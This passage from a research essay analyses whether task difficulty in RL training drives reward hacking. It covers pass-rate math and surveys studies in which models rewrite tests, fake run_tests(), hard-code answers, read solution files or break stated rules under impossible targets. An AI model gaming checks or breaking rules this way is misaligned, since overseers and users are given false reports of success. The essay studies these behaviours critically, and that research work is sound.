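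The interviewees described this as a floor, whereas 1a3orn treats a task that takes 64 tries as the ideal. One interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and another wanted "a smooth gradient" of difficulty. All three rates are below 50%, so the mix leans towards hard tasks, but much less than a curriculum made up of tasks near the floor. The interviews are a small, informal sample, and Barber and Denain don't say how many interviewees named each figure.

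### Two meanings of "edge of ability"

Mahrooghi and colleagues describe tasks with a pass rate near 50% as being at the "edge of the model's current solvability". Cai and colleagues use "edge-of-competence" for their Frontier problems, which a model passes at most 3% of the time. Both phrases suggest tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, but the pass rates differ by a factor of 16 or more. A lower pass rate raises the gain from bypassing the grader, so this difference matters a great deal for violations.

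A developer may choose tasks with a pass rate of a few percent even though, in theory, tasks at 50% give more learning signal. One reason is that the signal describes a single update, and the developer cares about total improvement. A task at 50% can gain at most 50 points of pass rate, while a task at 2% can gain up to 98.

The theory in Bae and colleagues contains a version of this point, although they use it to argue for 50%. They measure how far the current model is from the best model that training could reach on a task. That distance depends on β, which sets how strongly training penalizes the model for changing:

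log(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues replace this formula with a simpler expression, p(1 − p)/(2β²), which peaks at a pass rate of 50% but is a good approximation only when β is large. With β = 0.1, the full formula peaks at a pass rate of about 10%, and the distance is greater at 2% than at 50%.

Having more room to improve on a task doesn't mean a model will improve faster. Suppose a single number, the log-odds of passing, describes a model's skill at one task, and plain gradient ascent on the expected reward adjusts that number. The pass rate p then grows at a speed proportional to (p(1 − p))². In this simplified example, which is only an illustration, climbing from one success in 64 to 50% takes about 20 times as long as climbing from 50% to 70%.

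Developers who buy very hard tasks are therefore probably relying on what the model learns from other tasks. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees expected tasks with a 0% pass rate to become learnable after some training. Such a task gives no signal at first, so its pass rate can rise only if the model improves on other tasks. The two meanings are also less opposed than they look, because a task whose pass rate rises from 2% to 70% during training is near 50% for part of that time.

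The extra weight that GRPO gives to rare successes also makes hard tasks more attractive. In a group of 64, a lone pass gets an advantage of about +7.9, compared with +1 for each pass when half the group succeeds. A developer who has enough compute for large groups therefore gets a strong training signal from each rare success, but the signal is noisy because it depends on a single attempt.

Easy tasks may also do some harm. Fang and colleagues describe a dilemma in which hard problems give too little reward to learn from, while easy ones make a model overfit to familiar solution patterns, so that it solves fewer problems when it gets many tries. This is a reason to avoid tasks that a model nearly always passes, but it is little help in deciding whether a 2% pass rate is better than 50%.

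Developers also have a financial reason to prefer hard tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of most tasks at $200 to $2,000, and Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task. A task that the current model already passes half the time may be too easy for the next one, so a buyer would presumably pay more for a task that stays useful longer. But a task that the model never passes may be impossible. One interviewee would accept such a task only if a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

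## Whether the tasks that teach most also reward violations most

Premise 2 is exactly right about forbidden help that barely helps. Suppose the developer of the date project bans web searches, and a search would raise the model's chance of fixing the bug from 50% to 55%. On the ability scale of the Rasch model, that help is worth about δ = 0.2. A short step δ along the pass-rate curve raises the pass rate by about δ times the slope, p(1 − p), so

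q − p ≈ δ·p(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the learning signal times a constant, so the incentive to search is strongest on the tasks that teach the model most. If the developer moves to easier or harder tasks to weaken that incentive, the learning signal weakens in the same proportion.

The approximation becomes exact as δ approaches zero. It is close at δ = 0.2, where the true gain peaks at a pass rate of 47.5% rather than 50%. But p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.25, so the gain never exceeds about δ/4, or 5 percentage points at δ = 0.2. Premise 2 is therefore most accurate for violations that raise the pass rate least.

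For help of any strength, the exact relation is

q − p = p(1 − p) × (e^δ − 1) / (1 + p(e^δ − 1))

The last factor is the gain per unit of learning signal. A bypass that always works has q = 1 and a gain of 1 − p, so its gain per unit of learning signal is 1/p.

| Pass rate p | p(1 − p) | Gain per unit, slight help (δ = 0.2) | Gain per unit, strong help (δ = 2) | Gain per unit, bypass (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
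| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 5.7 | 50 |

For a bypass, premise 2 fails if "teach most" means a high p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. That learning signal peaks at a pass rate of 50%, where the gain from violating is only half of its maximum. The gain is largest on impossible tasks, which have no honest solution for the model to learn. On 1a3orn's ideal task, which the model passes once in 64 attempts, the gain is 0.98, so the claim very nearly holds there, but the learning signal is only 6% of its maximum.

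GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the ratios in the table, because in large groups it strengthens the push towards honest solutions and the push towards the violation by the same factor.

### Which successes training reinforces

How strongly training reinforces a violation also depends on the violation rate h. For a given h, the ratio q/p determines the share of rewarded attempts that contain the violation, which is

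hq / (hq + (1 − h)p)

Suppose a model rewrites the tests in 2% of its attempts and this always works. If its honest attempts at a task succeed half the time, 4% of its successes come from rewriting the tests. That share rises to 51% if honest attempts succeed 2% of the time, and to 100% if the task is impossible.

In terms of odds, the formula is (h / (1 − h)) × (q/p). If a developer trains the model to imitate its own successes, each round multiplies the odds of a violation by q/p. Starting from 2%, the bypass takes six rounds to reach half of all attempts on tasks with a 50% pass rate, but only one round on tasks with a 2% pass rate. These figures assume that p stays constant. In real training p also rises, and it rises faster on the tasks near 50%, so the contrast is probably larger.

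Some evidence points the other way. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured cheating as a share of the attempts that passed the visible tests, which is close to the quantity in the formula. Its trained models cheated at lower rates on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval problems. The paper attributes this to hacks being harder to carry out on harder problems. In that case q fell along with p, so the assumption of a constant q was wrong.

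GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, including those achieved by violating a constraint. In a group of G attempts with k successes, each success gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k), so a lone success among eight attempts gets 2.65, while each of four successes gets 1.0.

Suppose a GRPO group contains one successful test rewrite and seven honest attempts. On a task with an honest pass rate of 50%, the rewrite gets an average advantage of 0.93, because three or four honest attempts usually succeed too and raise the group's mean reward. The advantage rises to 2.52 at a pass rate of 2% and 2.65 on an impossible task. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, gives averages of 0.44, 0.86 and 0.88. It therefore still reinforces the rewrite about twice as strongly on the 2% task as on the 50% task, compared with 2.7 times under GRPO.

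*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the same difference in terms of what each algorithm maximizes. With large groups, Dr. GRPO maximizes the pass rate p, while GRPO maximizes 2·arcsin(√p), which is steepest near 0 and 1. Violations that raise the pass rate on an impossible task from 0% to 10% therefore increase GRPO's objective 3.2 times as much as an improvement from 50% to 60%.

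Small groups limit this effect. In a very large group, a success on a task with a 2% pass rate would get an advantage of √(0.98/0.02) = 7, but in a group of eight the advantage cannot exceed 2.65. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows more generally that GRPO's advantage estimates are too low for correct answers on hard tasks. A developer who enlarges the groups to fix this gives more weight to rare violations as well as to rare honest successes.

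### What violations do to the measured pass rate

The pass rate in a curriculum developer's training logs is the average reward, p + h(q − p), not p, so the error is largest on the tasks where violations raise the reward most. With h = 10% and q = 1, a task with a true pass rate of 50% appears to have a pass rate of 55%, which hardly matters. An impossible task appears to have a pass rate of 10%, well above the 2–3% floor that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, so it stays in training.

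Without violations, an impossible task wastes computation but does no harm, because all its attempts get the same score. Such waste is common. *PAPO* (2026) reports that in its runs with a 7B model, the share of attempts in groups with uniform scores rose from about 40% to 69%. But if one attempt in ten succeeds through a violation, 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, and the task starts to change the model. Each of these updates reinforces the violation, because no attempt can succeed honestly.

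The error grows as the model cheats more often. For an impossible task with q = 1, the measured p(1 − p) peaks when the model cheats in half of its attempts, so a curriculum that targets a 50% pass rate would then give the task top priority. If the developer drops tasks at a 70% pass rate, as one interviewee suggested, the task leaves training as apparently mastered once the model cheats in 70% of its attempts.

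Sorting tasks before training does not solve the problem. A model that cheats successfully in 1% of its attempts needs 100 attempts on average to get its first success on an impossible task. Under the bands that Cai and colleagues used, that task would count as Frontier, not Beyond. Their curriculum used maths problems, where cheating is harder, but a developer who applied the same bands to coding tasks could easily fill the hardest band with tasks that nobody can solve.

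Test tampering can also make a task look harder than it is, if the grading program restores the original tests. A model that passes a task 50% of the time when it tries to solve it, but does nothing except rewrite the tests in half of its attempts, would then pass only 25% of the time.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how large the error can get when a fine-tuned model is trained with GRPO on only 320 responses. The grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would have concluded that the model had mastered the tasks. The study counts accepted wrong answers, not broken instructions, so the constraint here is the implied one that an answer should be correct.

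Some developers check for such errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes AI judges that examine groups with no successful attempt and assess whether the task is really hard or the instructions, environment or grader are faulty. Others check whether successful solutions exploited gaps in the tests.

### Training runs that varied difficulty

Prime Intellect's experiment of May 2026 covers the widest range, from a task the model could not do at all to one it always did perfectly. The company's researchers trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters, for 100 steps to write short texts under a list of conditions. One prompt asked for a text about the benefits of exercise with nine conditions, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward combined the score on these conditions with a hidden score for the word "silver", which the task prompt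 never mentioned:

reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

Here w is the weight of the hidden score. Prime Intellect does not report the value of w for these runs. The researchers varied difficulty by changing how many conditions counted and how the scores combined. For each version, they recorded how many steps it took for half of the texts to contain the word.

| Version of the task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
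|---|---|---|
| A text must meet every condition to score | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one condition is enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | 0.67 rising to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | 0.72 rising to 0.9 | 77 |

In its summary, Prime Intellect recommends moderate difficulty and says that on tasks that are too hard, hacking becomes the main way to raise the reward. The table supports a weaker conclusion. All five runs hacked, and difficulty changed only how fast they did so, by a factor of about two. The two moderate versions are 19 steps apart, and the faster one is only 7 steps slower than one of the versions that was too easy. Prime Intellect gives a single figure for each version, so it is hard to tell how much of this order would hold if the runs were repeated.

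The reward also differs from the pass-or-fail reward in the date task, where a violation gains almost nothing once the model nearly always succeeds honestly. Here the bonus for "silver" is added to the visible score, so the word gains about w at every difficulty unless it spoils one of the conditions. The runs differed in how much the visible score competed with this bonus. If all the texts in a group have the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, only the hidden word separates them. An algorithm that divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would then give a lone "silver" among eight texts the full advantage of 2.65, however small w is. So the result for tasks that are too hard should also hold for pass-or-fail rewards, but the result for tasks that are too easy probably doesn't.

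In the five runs in the table, using the word "silver" broke no rule. Prime Intellect also tried two variants in which it did. In one, the prompt said that no word could contain the letter "v". The company reports that this made hacking worse, and attributes the effect to the rule excluding many ordinary words, which made the visible score harder to raise. In the other, a system prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours. Hacking took off at step 41 with this instruction and at step 64 without it. For a model with three billion parameters, it took off at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Prime Intellect suspects that naming metals made the word "silver" more likely. Models this small are poor at following prohibitions, so the result is only weak evidence about stated rules in larger ones.

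Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on LeetCode programming problems. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. The model could get full reward by writing its own version of that function. Nothing in the prompt forbade this, so the constraint was implied. They used three equally sized sets of problems, on which the untrained model's pass rates were 20%, 38% and 49%, and ran each condition ten times.

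Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended up hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. That difference could partly be luck, but hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easiest set, a statistically significant delay (p < 0.001). Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems don't seem to have merely postponed the hacking.

This result goes against premise 2. By the p(1 − p) measure, the learning signal rises from 0.16 on the hardest set to 0.25 on the easiest, yet the easiest set produced the least hacking. But these are averages over many problems, and a set in which the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest would also have a 50% pass rate, with no learning signal. The gain from hacking better explains why the easiest set produced the least of it. If the fake function always works, the gain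 falls from 0.80 on the hardest set to 0.51 on the easiest. A gain of 0.51 is still large, which fits with most of the easy runs hacking anyway.

Wong and colleagues found that hacking breaks out when the average solve rate is about 35%, so it can take over long before tasks are so hard that the model succeeds only once in 64 attempts. Easier data did not help everywhere. In another of their environments, where the model hacks by inventing facts for biographies, easier prompts made one of the monitored set-ups slightly worse.

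Replacing hard problems with easy ones changes many things besides the pass rate. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, came closer to isolating the effect of how much reward a model can earn honestly. They let two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, overwrite the test function on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The prompt neither suggested nor forbade this. In the first ten steps the models often rewrote the tests, but kept checks that their own solutions then failed. In the terms used here, h was high but q was low, and the behaviour faded. From about step 10 to step 25 the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that always pass.

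By the end of the original training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to rewriting tests, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. Wu and Tang then kept the problems the same and limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting tests. This is the best evidence that a shortage of reward from correct solutions drives the change, apart from any other differences between hard and easy problems.

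The order of the tasks also matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs of Qwen3 models on LeetCode problems, most of them with the same run_tests() loophole. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts hack. Onset came earlier when the problems were sorted from easy to hard than in many other orders. They suggest this is because the hard problems come late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Four orders that they designed by hand and picked with a simulator delayed onset by an average of 96.6% compared with four baseline orders.

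Deng and colleagues also found that more attempts per problem can make hacking start earlier. If a model hacks in 0.5% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has an 8% chance of containing at least one hack, and a group of 64 has a 27% chance. Developers who train on very hard tasks need large groups to get any honest successes, so they also get more hacks. However, a model's hacking rate before training did not determine when hacking took over, and some models that started with higher rates took longer to reach that point.

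### Hard problems with and without hacking

Other training runs used only hard problems, so they can't show the effect of difficulty, but in some of them the agents were told the rule. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (March 2025), describes an agent in a frontier training run at OpenAI that called a genuine solution hard and then made the verification function always return true. In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues told agents not to modify the tests, and the rate of cheating still rose steadily during training.

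The set-up closest to the one that worries 1a3orn is in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers trained four open models on programming contest problems, after removing every problem Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. The models being trained solved the remaining problems less than 2% of the time. The system prompt described three ways to cheat the grader and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway, at most of the settings the researchers tried.

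When the honest pass rate is below 2%, a bypass that always works gains at least 0.98, so the result is what premise 1 predicts for stated rules. But the prompt also explained how to cheat, which must have made the violations easier to find. In another version, the researchers left the explanations out of the prompt and taught the models about the cheats through synthetic documents. The two Olmo models still learned to cheat. The two GPT-OSS models did not, although the problems were just as hard, so difficulty alone was not enough to produce cheating.

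In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the system prompt described the hacks under five framings, from requesting them to banning them. All four models hacked. The bans delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, reports the clearest failure to produce hacking. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checked which solutions were correct. The problem descriptions contained disguised hints about the exploit but did not forbid it, so the constraint was again implied. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, varying the settings, the mix of exploits and the number of turns. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt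 told them to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward.

Wong and colleagues got a smaller Qwen 3 model to hack in every run on their hard set. The most obvious difference from EleutherAI's experiment is that Wong's loophole worked on every problem, so each successful hack made hacking more likely on all the others. EleutherAI's models had to find a different exploit for each type of grader. If the exploits were spread evenly, each one worked on only about 29 problems.

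EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models are slow to transfer hacking from one problem to another, and a further experiment supports this. Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were fine-tuned on 13 types of exploit and tested on 13 others. Both found about 35% of the new types when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen fewer than 5%. The reinforcement learning runs may have produced even less hacking than measured, because some of the flawed graders also passed honest code with bugs, and those passes counted as hacks.

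## Whether models violate rules more often on harder tasks

Part of premise 3 is that, within a single attempt, a model whose honest work is failing will break a rule to finish. Researchers can test this on models that have finished training and no longer learn from the result. If the claim is right, the violation rate h should rise when researchers make a task harder and change nothing else.

Difficulty is hard to vary on its own, because a harder task usually takes longer and may also offer different exploits or have less clear rules. The evidence so far suggests that difficulty raises the violation rate when an exploit is readily available. In the one large test on realistic work, however, the average rise was only a few percentage points, and unclear rules may matter more than difficulty.

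### Early observations

The idea that models break rules more often on harder tasks gained support from observations rather than experiments. Roth and colleagues report that METR found OpenAI's o3 hacking in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR also counted 18 hacks in 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on RE-Bench and HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gabor and colleagues compare this with the 0.7% they measured for GPT-5 on coding problems with fair tests, and suggest that METR's more complex tasks may explain the gap. But their 0.7% is one hack in 145 problems, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

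Everyday use gives a similar impression. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cheated quite often on very difficult tasks during long autonomous runs. The models also oversold unfinished work, mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard to check. These properties tend to occur together, so these observations can't show which of them matters. The post also acknowledges that its author's unusual way of using the models probably makes the problems more frequent.

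Palisade Research reported that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, gamed a chess task. A strong opponent may have led them to do this, but the agents also had access to the full codebase, as Roth and colleagues note, so the exploit was easy. Single incidents are even harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation, but this doesn't show whether they would have done the same in an easier one.

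### Games with adjustable difficulty

Roth and colleagues came closest to changing difficulty alone. They made five versions of Wordle, from six guesses down to two, and five of Tower of Hanoi, with more disks each time. For five versions of the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, they scrambled the starting board with between 5 and 50 random moves. Five models each played every version ten times, for a total of 750 games. Every game had two planted exploits, a hidden file with the solution and a bug in the game's source code.

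The hack rate rose steadily with difficulty for most models in most games. In one two-guess game of Wordle, a model read the source code and found that the game padded short guesses with letters from the secret word. It planned to use this bug, then also looked for a file containing the answer.

With only ten games per version, a rise from two hacks to five would be well within chance (p = 0.35 on Fisher's exact test), so the evidence is that the pattern repeats across models and games. Roth and colleagues plot the hack rates but don't list them or report how often the models won honestly at each level. The results therefore can't show whether hacking rises when the pass rate is near 50% or only when honest play is almost hopeless, as it must be with two guesses at Wordle.

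Placing a large disk on a smaller one in Tower of Hanoi, or guessing a short word in Wordle, breaks a stated rule of the game, while opening the solution file breaks only an implied constraint. The published rates combine both kinds of violation, so they don't show whether difficulty raises violations of stated rules as much as violations of implied ones.

Wordle helps separate difficulty from length because the harder version, with two guesses instead of six, ends sooner. If models hacked only because long tasks give them more opportunities, they should hack less in the two-guess game. Roth and colleagues chose Wordle to illustrate how difficulty makes hacking more likely, which suggests that models hacked more in the two-guess game.

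### Longer tasks

Thaman ran a more realistic test, in which 13 models attempted standard and hard versions of the benchmark's multi-step tasks. The rules against shortcuts were mostly implied, and every model violated them more often on the hard versions. The average violation rate rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%.

Thaman concludes that models choose exploits when honest solutions become complex relative to the available shortcuts. But the hard versions had tighter time and memory limits and more decoy files, as well as stricter checks. The extra decoys could have given models more opportunities for violations, because Thaman's policy for restricting file access lists decoys alongside cached answers as material that an agent might exploit.

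Another explanation is that harder tasks take more tool calls, which gives a model more chances to break a rule. Suppose each tool call has the same chance of being a violation, however hard the task is. Honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the hard ones, so a model that violates a rule in a share h of standard runs would do so in a share 1 − (1 − h)^(23/12) of hard runs. The table compares this prediction with the results for eight of the models.

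| Model | Standard versions | Hard versions | Hard versions, predicted from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

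For the seven models that hacked in more than 3% of standard runs, the rate predicted from length alone is within 2.6 percentage points of the actual rate, so length could account for nearly all of the increase. The six models that rarely hacked did so on hard versions at rates 1 to 3 points above the prediction. Difficulty may have had its own effect on these models, but their rates are based on very few violations.

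The reported percentages also don't fit the reported sample sizes. Thaman lists 40 task instances and 35 chains of tasks per model. If each instance counts as six scored steps, there are 275 observations per model, which matches the published confidence intervals. The smallest rates possible with 275 observations are 0%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 1.1%, but Thaman reports rates of 0.6%, 0.8% and 0.9%. The rates by job type fit even less well. DeepSeek-V3's rate on data pipelines is 0.4%, which requires at least 223 observations, but the design provides only about 60 for each job type. Unreported extra runs or some weighting of the results could explain the mismatch. Thaman planned to release the data on publication, which would allow others to check. Until then, even the agreement between the 13 models deserves some caution.

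The chains give a second measure of length. Each step in a chain needs the output of the previous one, so the chance of finishing honestly falls with every step. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a chain of five succeeds 59% of the time. Thaman found few exploits in chains of one or two steps, a moderate rise up to four steps and a sharp jump at five, where the average exploit rate was 8.1%. The rate levelled off or fell slightly at six and seven steps.

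Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. On this account, the rate jumps because the agent can no longer verify its own work, not because the work is hard. But each model ran only five chains of each length, so the 8.1% rate at five steps amounts to about five of 65 chains. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as validating email addresses, showed the same general trend at lower rates, with 2.3% at five steps. None of the steps in these chains is hard, so length probably has some effect of its own.

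Longer sessions also give a model more time to find an exploit. In another experiment, Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with full memory of the earlier games. The models often played several games before first opening the solution file, but after that they almost always opened it again.

### More data and fewer hacks

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found that hacking fell as data sets grew. Seven coding agents wrote programs to predict a target from 50 numerical features and tried to improve their score on a public test set. The researchers planted shortcuts that raise the public score but fail on a held-out set hidden from the agents. Language models judged whether each final program was a hack. The hack rate was 70.7% with 100 rows of data, 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. The prompt explicitly banned such shortcuts in half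 of the runs and left the ban implied in the other half.

Prasad and colleagues think larger data sets make honest prediction easier, so agents need the shortcut less. This would support the link between difficulty and hacking. But the pattern did not appear in one of the three tasks, where rows from the same source, such as one device, occur in both the training data and the public test set. A program can then look up the average for each source instead of predicting. More data makes honest prediction easier in this task too, but the lookup is simple at any data size.

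In the second task, each row of the public test set has four near-copies in the training data, with exactly the same target. With 100 rows, the 80 training rows are copies of only 20 originals. An ordinary linear model with 50 features can fit 20 originals perfectly, including the random part of each target, so it would score almost perfectly on the public test set and badly on new data, even if the agent never noticed the copies. The judges were told to count a program with clean code as a hack if it showed this gap between the two scores. With 10,000 rows there are 2,000 originals, too many for a linear model to memorize, so the agent would have to choose a method that looks up similar rows to produce the same gap. Some of the hacking at 100 rows was therefore probably accidental.

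The third task has no signal because its labels are coin flips. Without cheating, expected accuracy is 50% at every data set size, so size doesn't affect difficulty. It does affect how easily an agent can get a good public score by luck. If an agent tries 30 programs that guess at random and keeps the best, its public score will average about 73% with 20 test labels but only 52% with 2,000. Data set size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty here, since a smaller set makes it easier to cheat, sometimes by accident.

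### Tasks with no honest solution

The gain from a reliable violation is largest when no honest attempt can succeed, so impossible tasks should produce the most violations. Yet the coin-flip task produced the fewest hacks of the three, at 16.3%, compared with 72.5% for the near-copies and 82.5% for the shared sources. This seems to contradict premise 3, but the count leaves out many violations. The instructions allowed agents to use the test labels only through the official scoring program, but Prasad and colleagues report that agents frequently read the labels anyway and used them to compare candidate programs. The judges did not count this as hacking unless the final program contained the leak or scored much better on the public set than on new data. The share of runs that broke the stated rule must have been higher than 16.3%, but Prasad and colleagues don't give a figure.

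Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found what looks like the opposite of the expected effect of difficulty. They took 80 easy and 80 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, and altered one test in each so that it demanded a wrong answer. The models had three tries and saw the results of each. The prompt did not forbid special-casing the wrong test, so the constraint was implied. A run counted as gaming if the program passed every test. Of the eight settings studied, the easy problems had one of the three highest average gaming rates, and the hard problems did not.

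The difference is weak evidence of how often models try to cheat. The altered test makes the honest pass rate, p, zero in both sets. To pass an easy problem, a model has to solve it and add a special case for the wrong test. A hard problem also requires it to solve the harder remaining part or fake the answers to many tests. The hard set therefore lowers q, the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds. Since the researchers measured successful violations, h × q, a lower rate on hard problems is compatible with any number of failed attempts.

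Another of their settings combines an unreachable target with stated rules. A model plays a sales agent on the last day of the quarter, $45,000 short of its quota, and the only valid order in its inbox is worth about $30,000. Its instructions are to avoid discounts above 10% and to avoid selling a product that the company is about to discontinue, but customers offer deals that would break these rules. The average gaming rate here was also among the three highest. When the researchers explicitly told the models not to use the exploits, the rate fell almost to zero. The models therefore broke softly worded rules under an impossible target, but the researchers did not test a reachable quota, so the results don't show how much the impossibility contributed.

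Unreachable targets do not always lead to cheating. Before building their benchmark, Prasad and colleagues ran agents on *autoresearch*, an open-source project in which an agent improves the training of a small language model. They reduced the computing time per experiment, set targets the agents could not reach, and told them that a funding demonstration depended on the results. None of these runs showed clear cheating. The researchers suspect that the strict experimental procedure helped, and that the agents could always make another small, legitimate change because the task was open-ended. They ran only a few agents a few times, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that failing agents are less likely to cheat when they still have legitimate options to try.

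### Hard problems and unfair ones

Gabor and colleagues accidentally tested how much unclear rules matter. Nine of the 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in their benchmark turned out to be ambiguous because their tests either accept only one of several correct answers or contradict the problem description. An agent can solve these problems correctly and still fail. The rule against faking test results was implied in both the ambiguous problems and the rest.

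Their results for three commercial coding agents can be used to compare what happened when the agents did not solve a problem legitimately. The numbers below are converted from the published percentages. A hack here means the agent wrote the expected answers into its program or read them from the test file.

| Agent | Fair problems not solved | Hacks among them | Ambiguous problems not solved | Hacks among them |
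|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 33 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 84 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 54 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

On fair problems, the agents hacked in 4 of the 171 cases they did not solve (2.3%). On ambiguous problems, they hacked in 9 of 22 (41%). If failure alone pushed models to cheat, the rate on fair problems should be much higher. However, the agents had only ten minutes per problem, and Gabor and colleagues suggest that more time might have let the agents realize when they could not solve one.

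The comparison has weaknesses. It uses the same nine ambiguous problems for each agent, and some of these were practically impossible to pass without hard-coding the answers, so they differ from the fair problems in pass rate as well as clarity. Hard-coding is also easier to justify when a test rejects a correct answer.

The result also depends on what counts as a violation. Claude Code gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 30 of the 84 fair problems it failed to solve. These programs pass some or all of the tests without solving the general problem, for example by trying every possibility for small inputs and always returning zero for large ones. Gabor and colleagues class them as misaligned but not as reward hacking, because such a program can also be an honest best effort. If heuristic solutions break an implied rule that a program should solve the general problem,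 Claude Code broke it in 39% of its failures, Codex in 6% and Gemini CLI in none. That would fit premise 3 for Claude Code, but hardly at all for the other two.

Two of Claude Code's three hacks on fair problems failed even the visible tests, because the hard-coded programs covered only some of those tests.

### Stronger and weaker models on the same tasks

Another approach is to compare models on the same tasks. Weaker models find them harder, so they should hack more if difficulty drives hacking. Gabor and colleagues tested ten models with the same agent software and found that hack rates generally fell as solve rates rose. But the models also differ in age, and companies have worked to reduce hacking, so newer models could hack less because of their training even if difficulty had no effect.

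Hacking rates do not follow ability when models from different companies are compared. In Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard versions while o3 hacked in 11.8% of runs. DeepSeek-V3 completed only 77.8% of tasks and hacked in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which shares V3's architecture and initial training but went through far more reinforcement learning, completed 81.2% of tasks and hacked in 13.9% of runs. How a company trains a model matters more here than how hard the model finds the tasks.

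Roth and colleagues' leaderboard of 12 models does not support a link either. If weaker players hacked more, models' hack rates would correlate negatively with how often they win without hacking. The correlation is +0.33, and drops to +0.08 without Google's small Gemma 4 model, which rarely wins and rarely hacks. Weak models may be bad at finding exploits as well as at winning, which would hide an effect of difficulty. Skill at finding exploits could also explain why stronger models generally cheat more in *ImpossibleBench*.

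### Stricter graders and prompts

Thaman also tested how much the environment contributes to violations. In the ordinary set-up, agents could read files belonging to the grader. In a second set of runs, those files were out of reach, intermediate results varied randomly between runs, each step was verified separately, and the grader enforced strict formats from outside the agent's workspace. Together, these four protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. Individually, enforcing strict formats from outside the workspace helped most, reducing the rate to 3.8%, while varying intermediate results reduced it only to 5.2%.

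The 6.5% figure is higher than the 4.6% average for the standard versions, perhaps because it includes some hard versions, but Thaman does not explain the difference.

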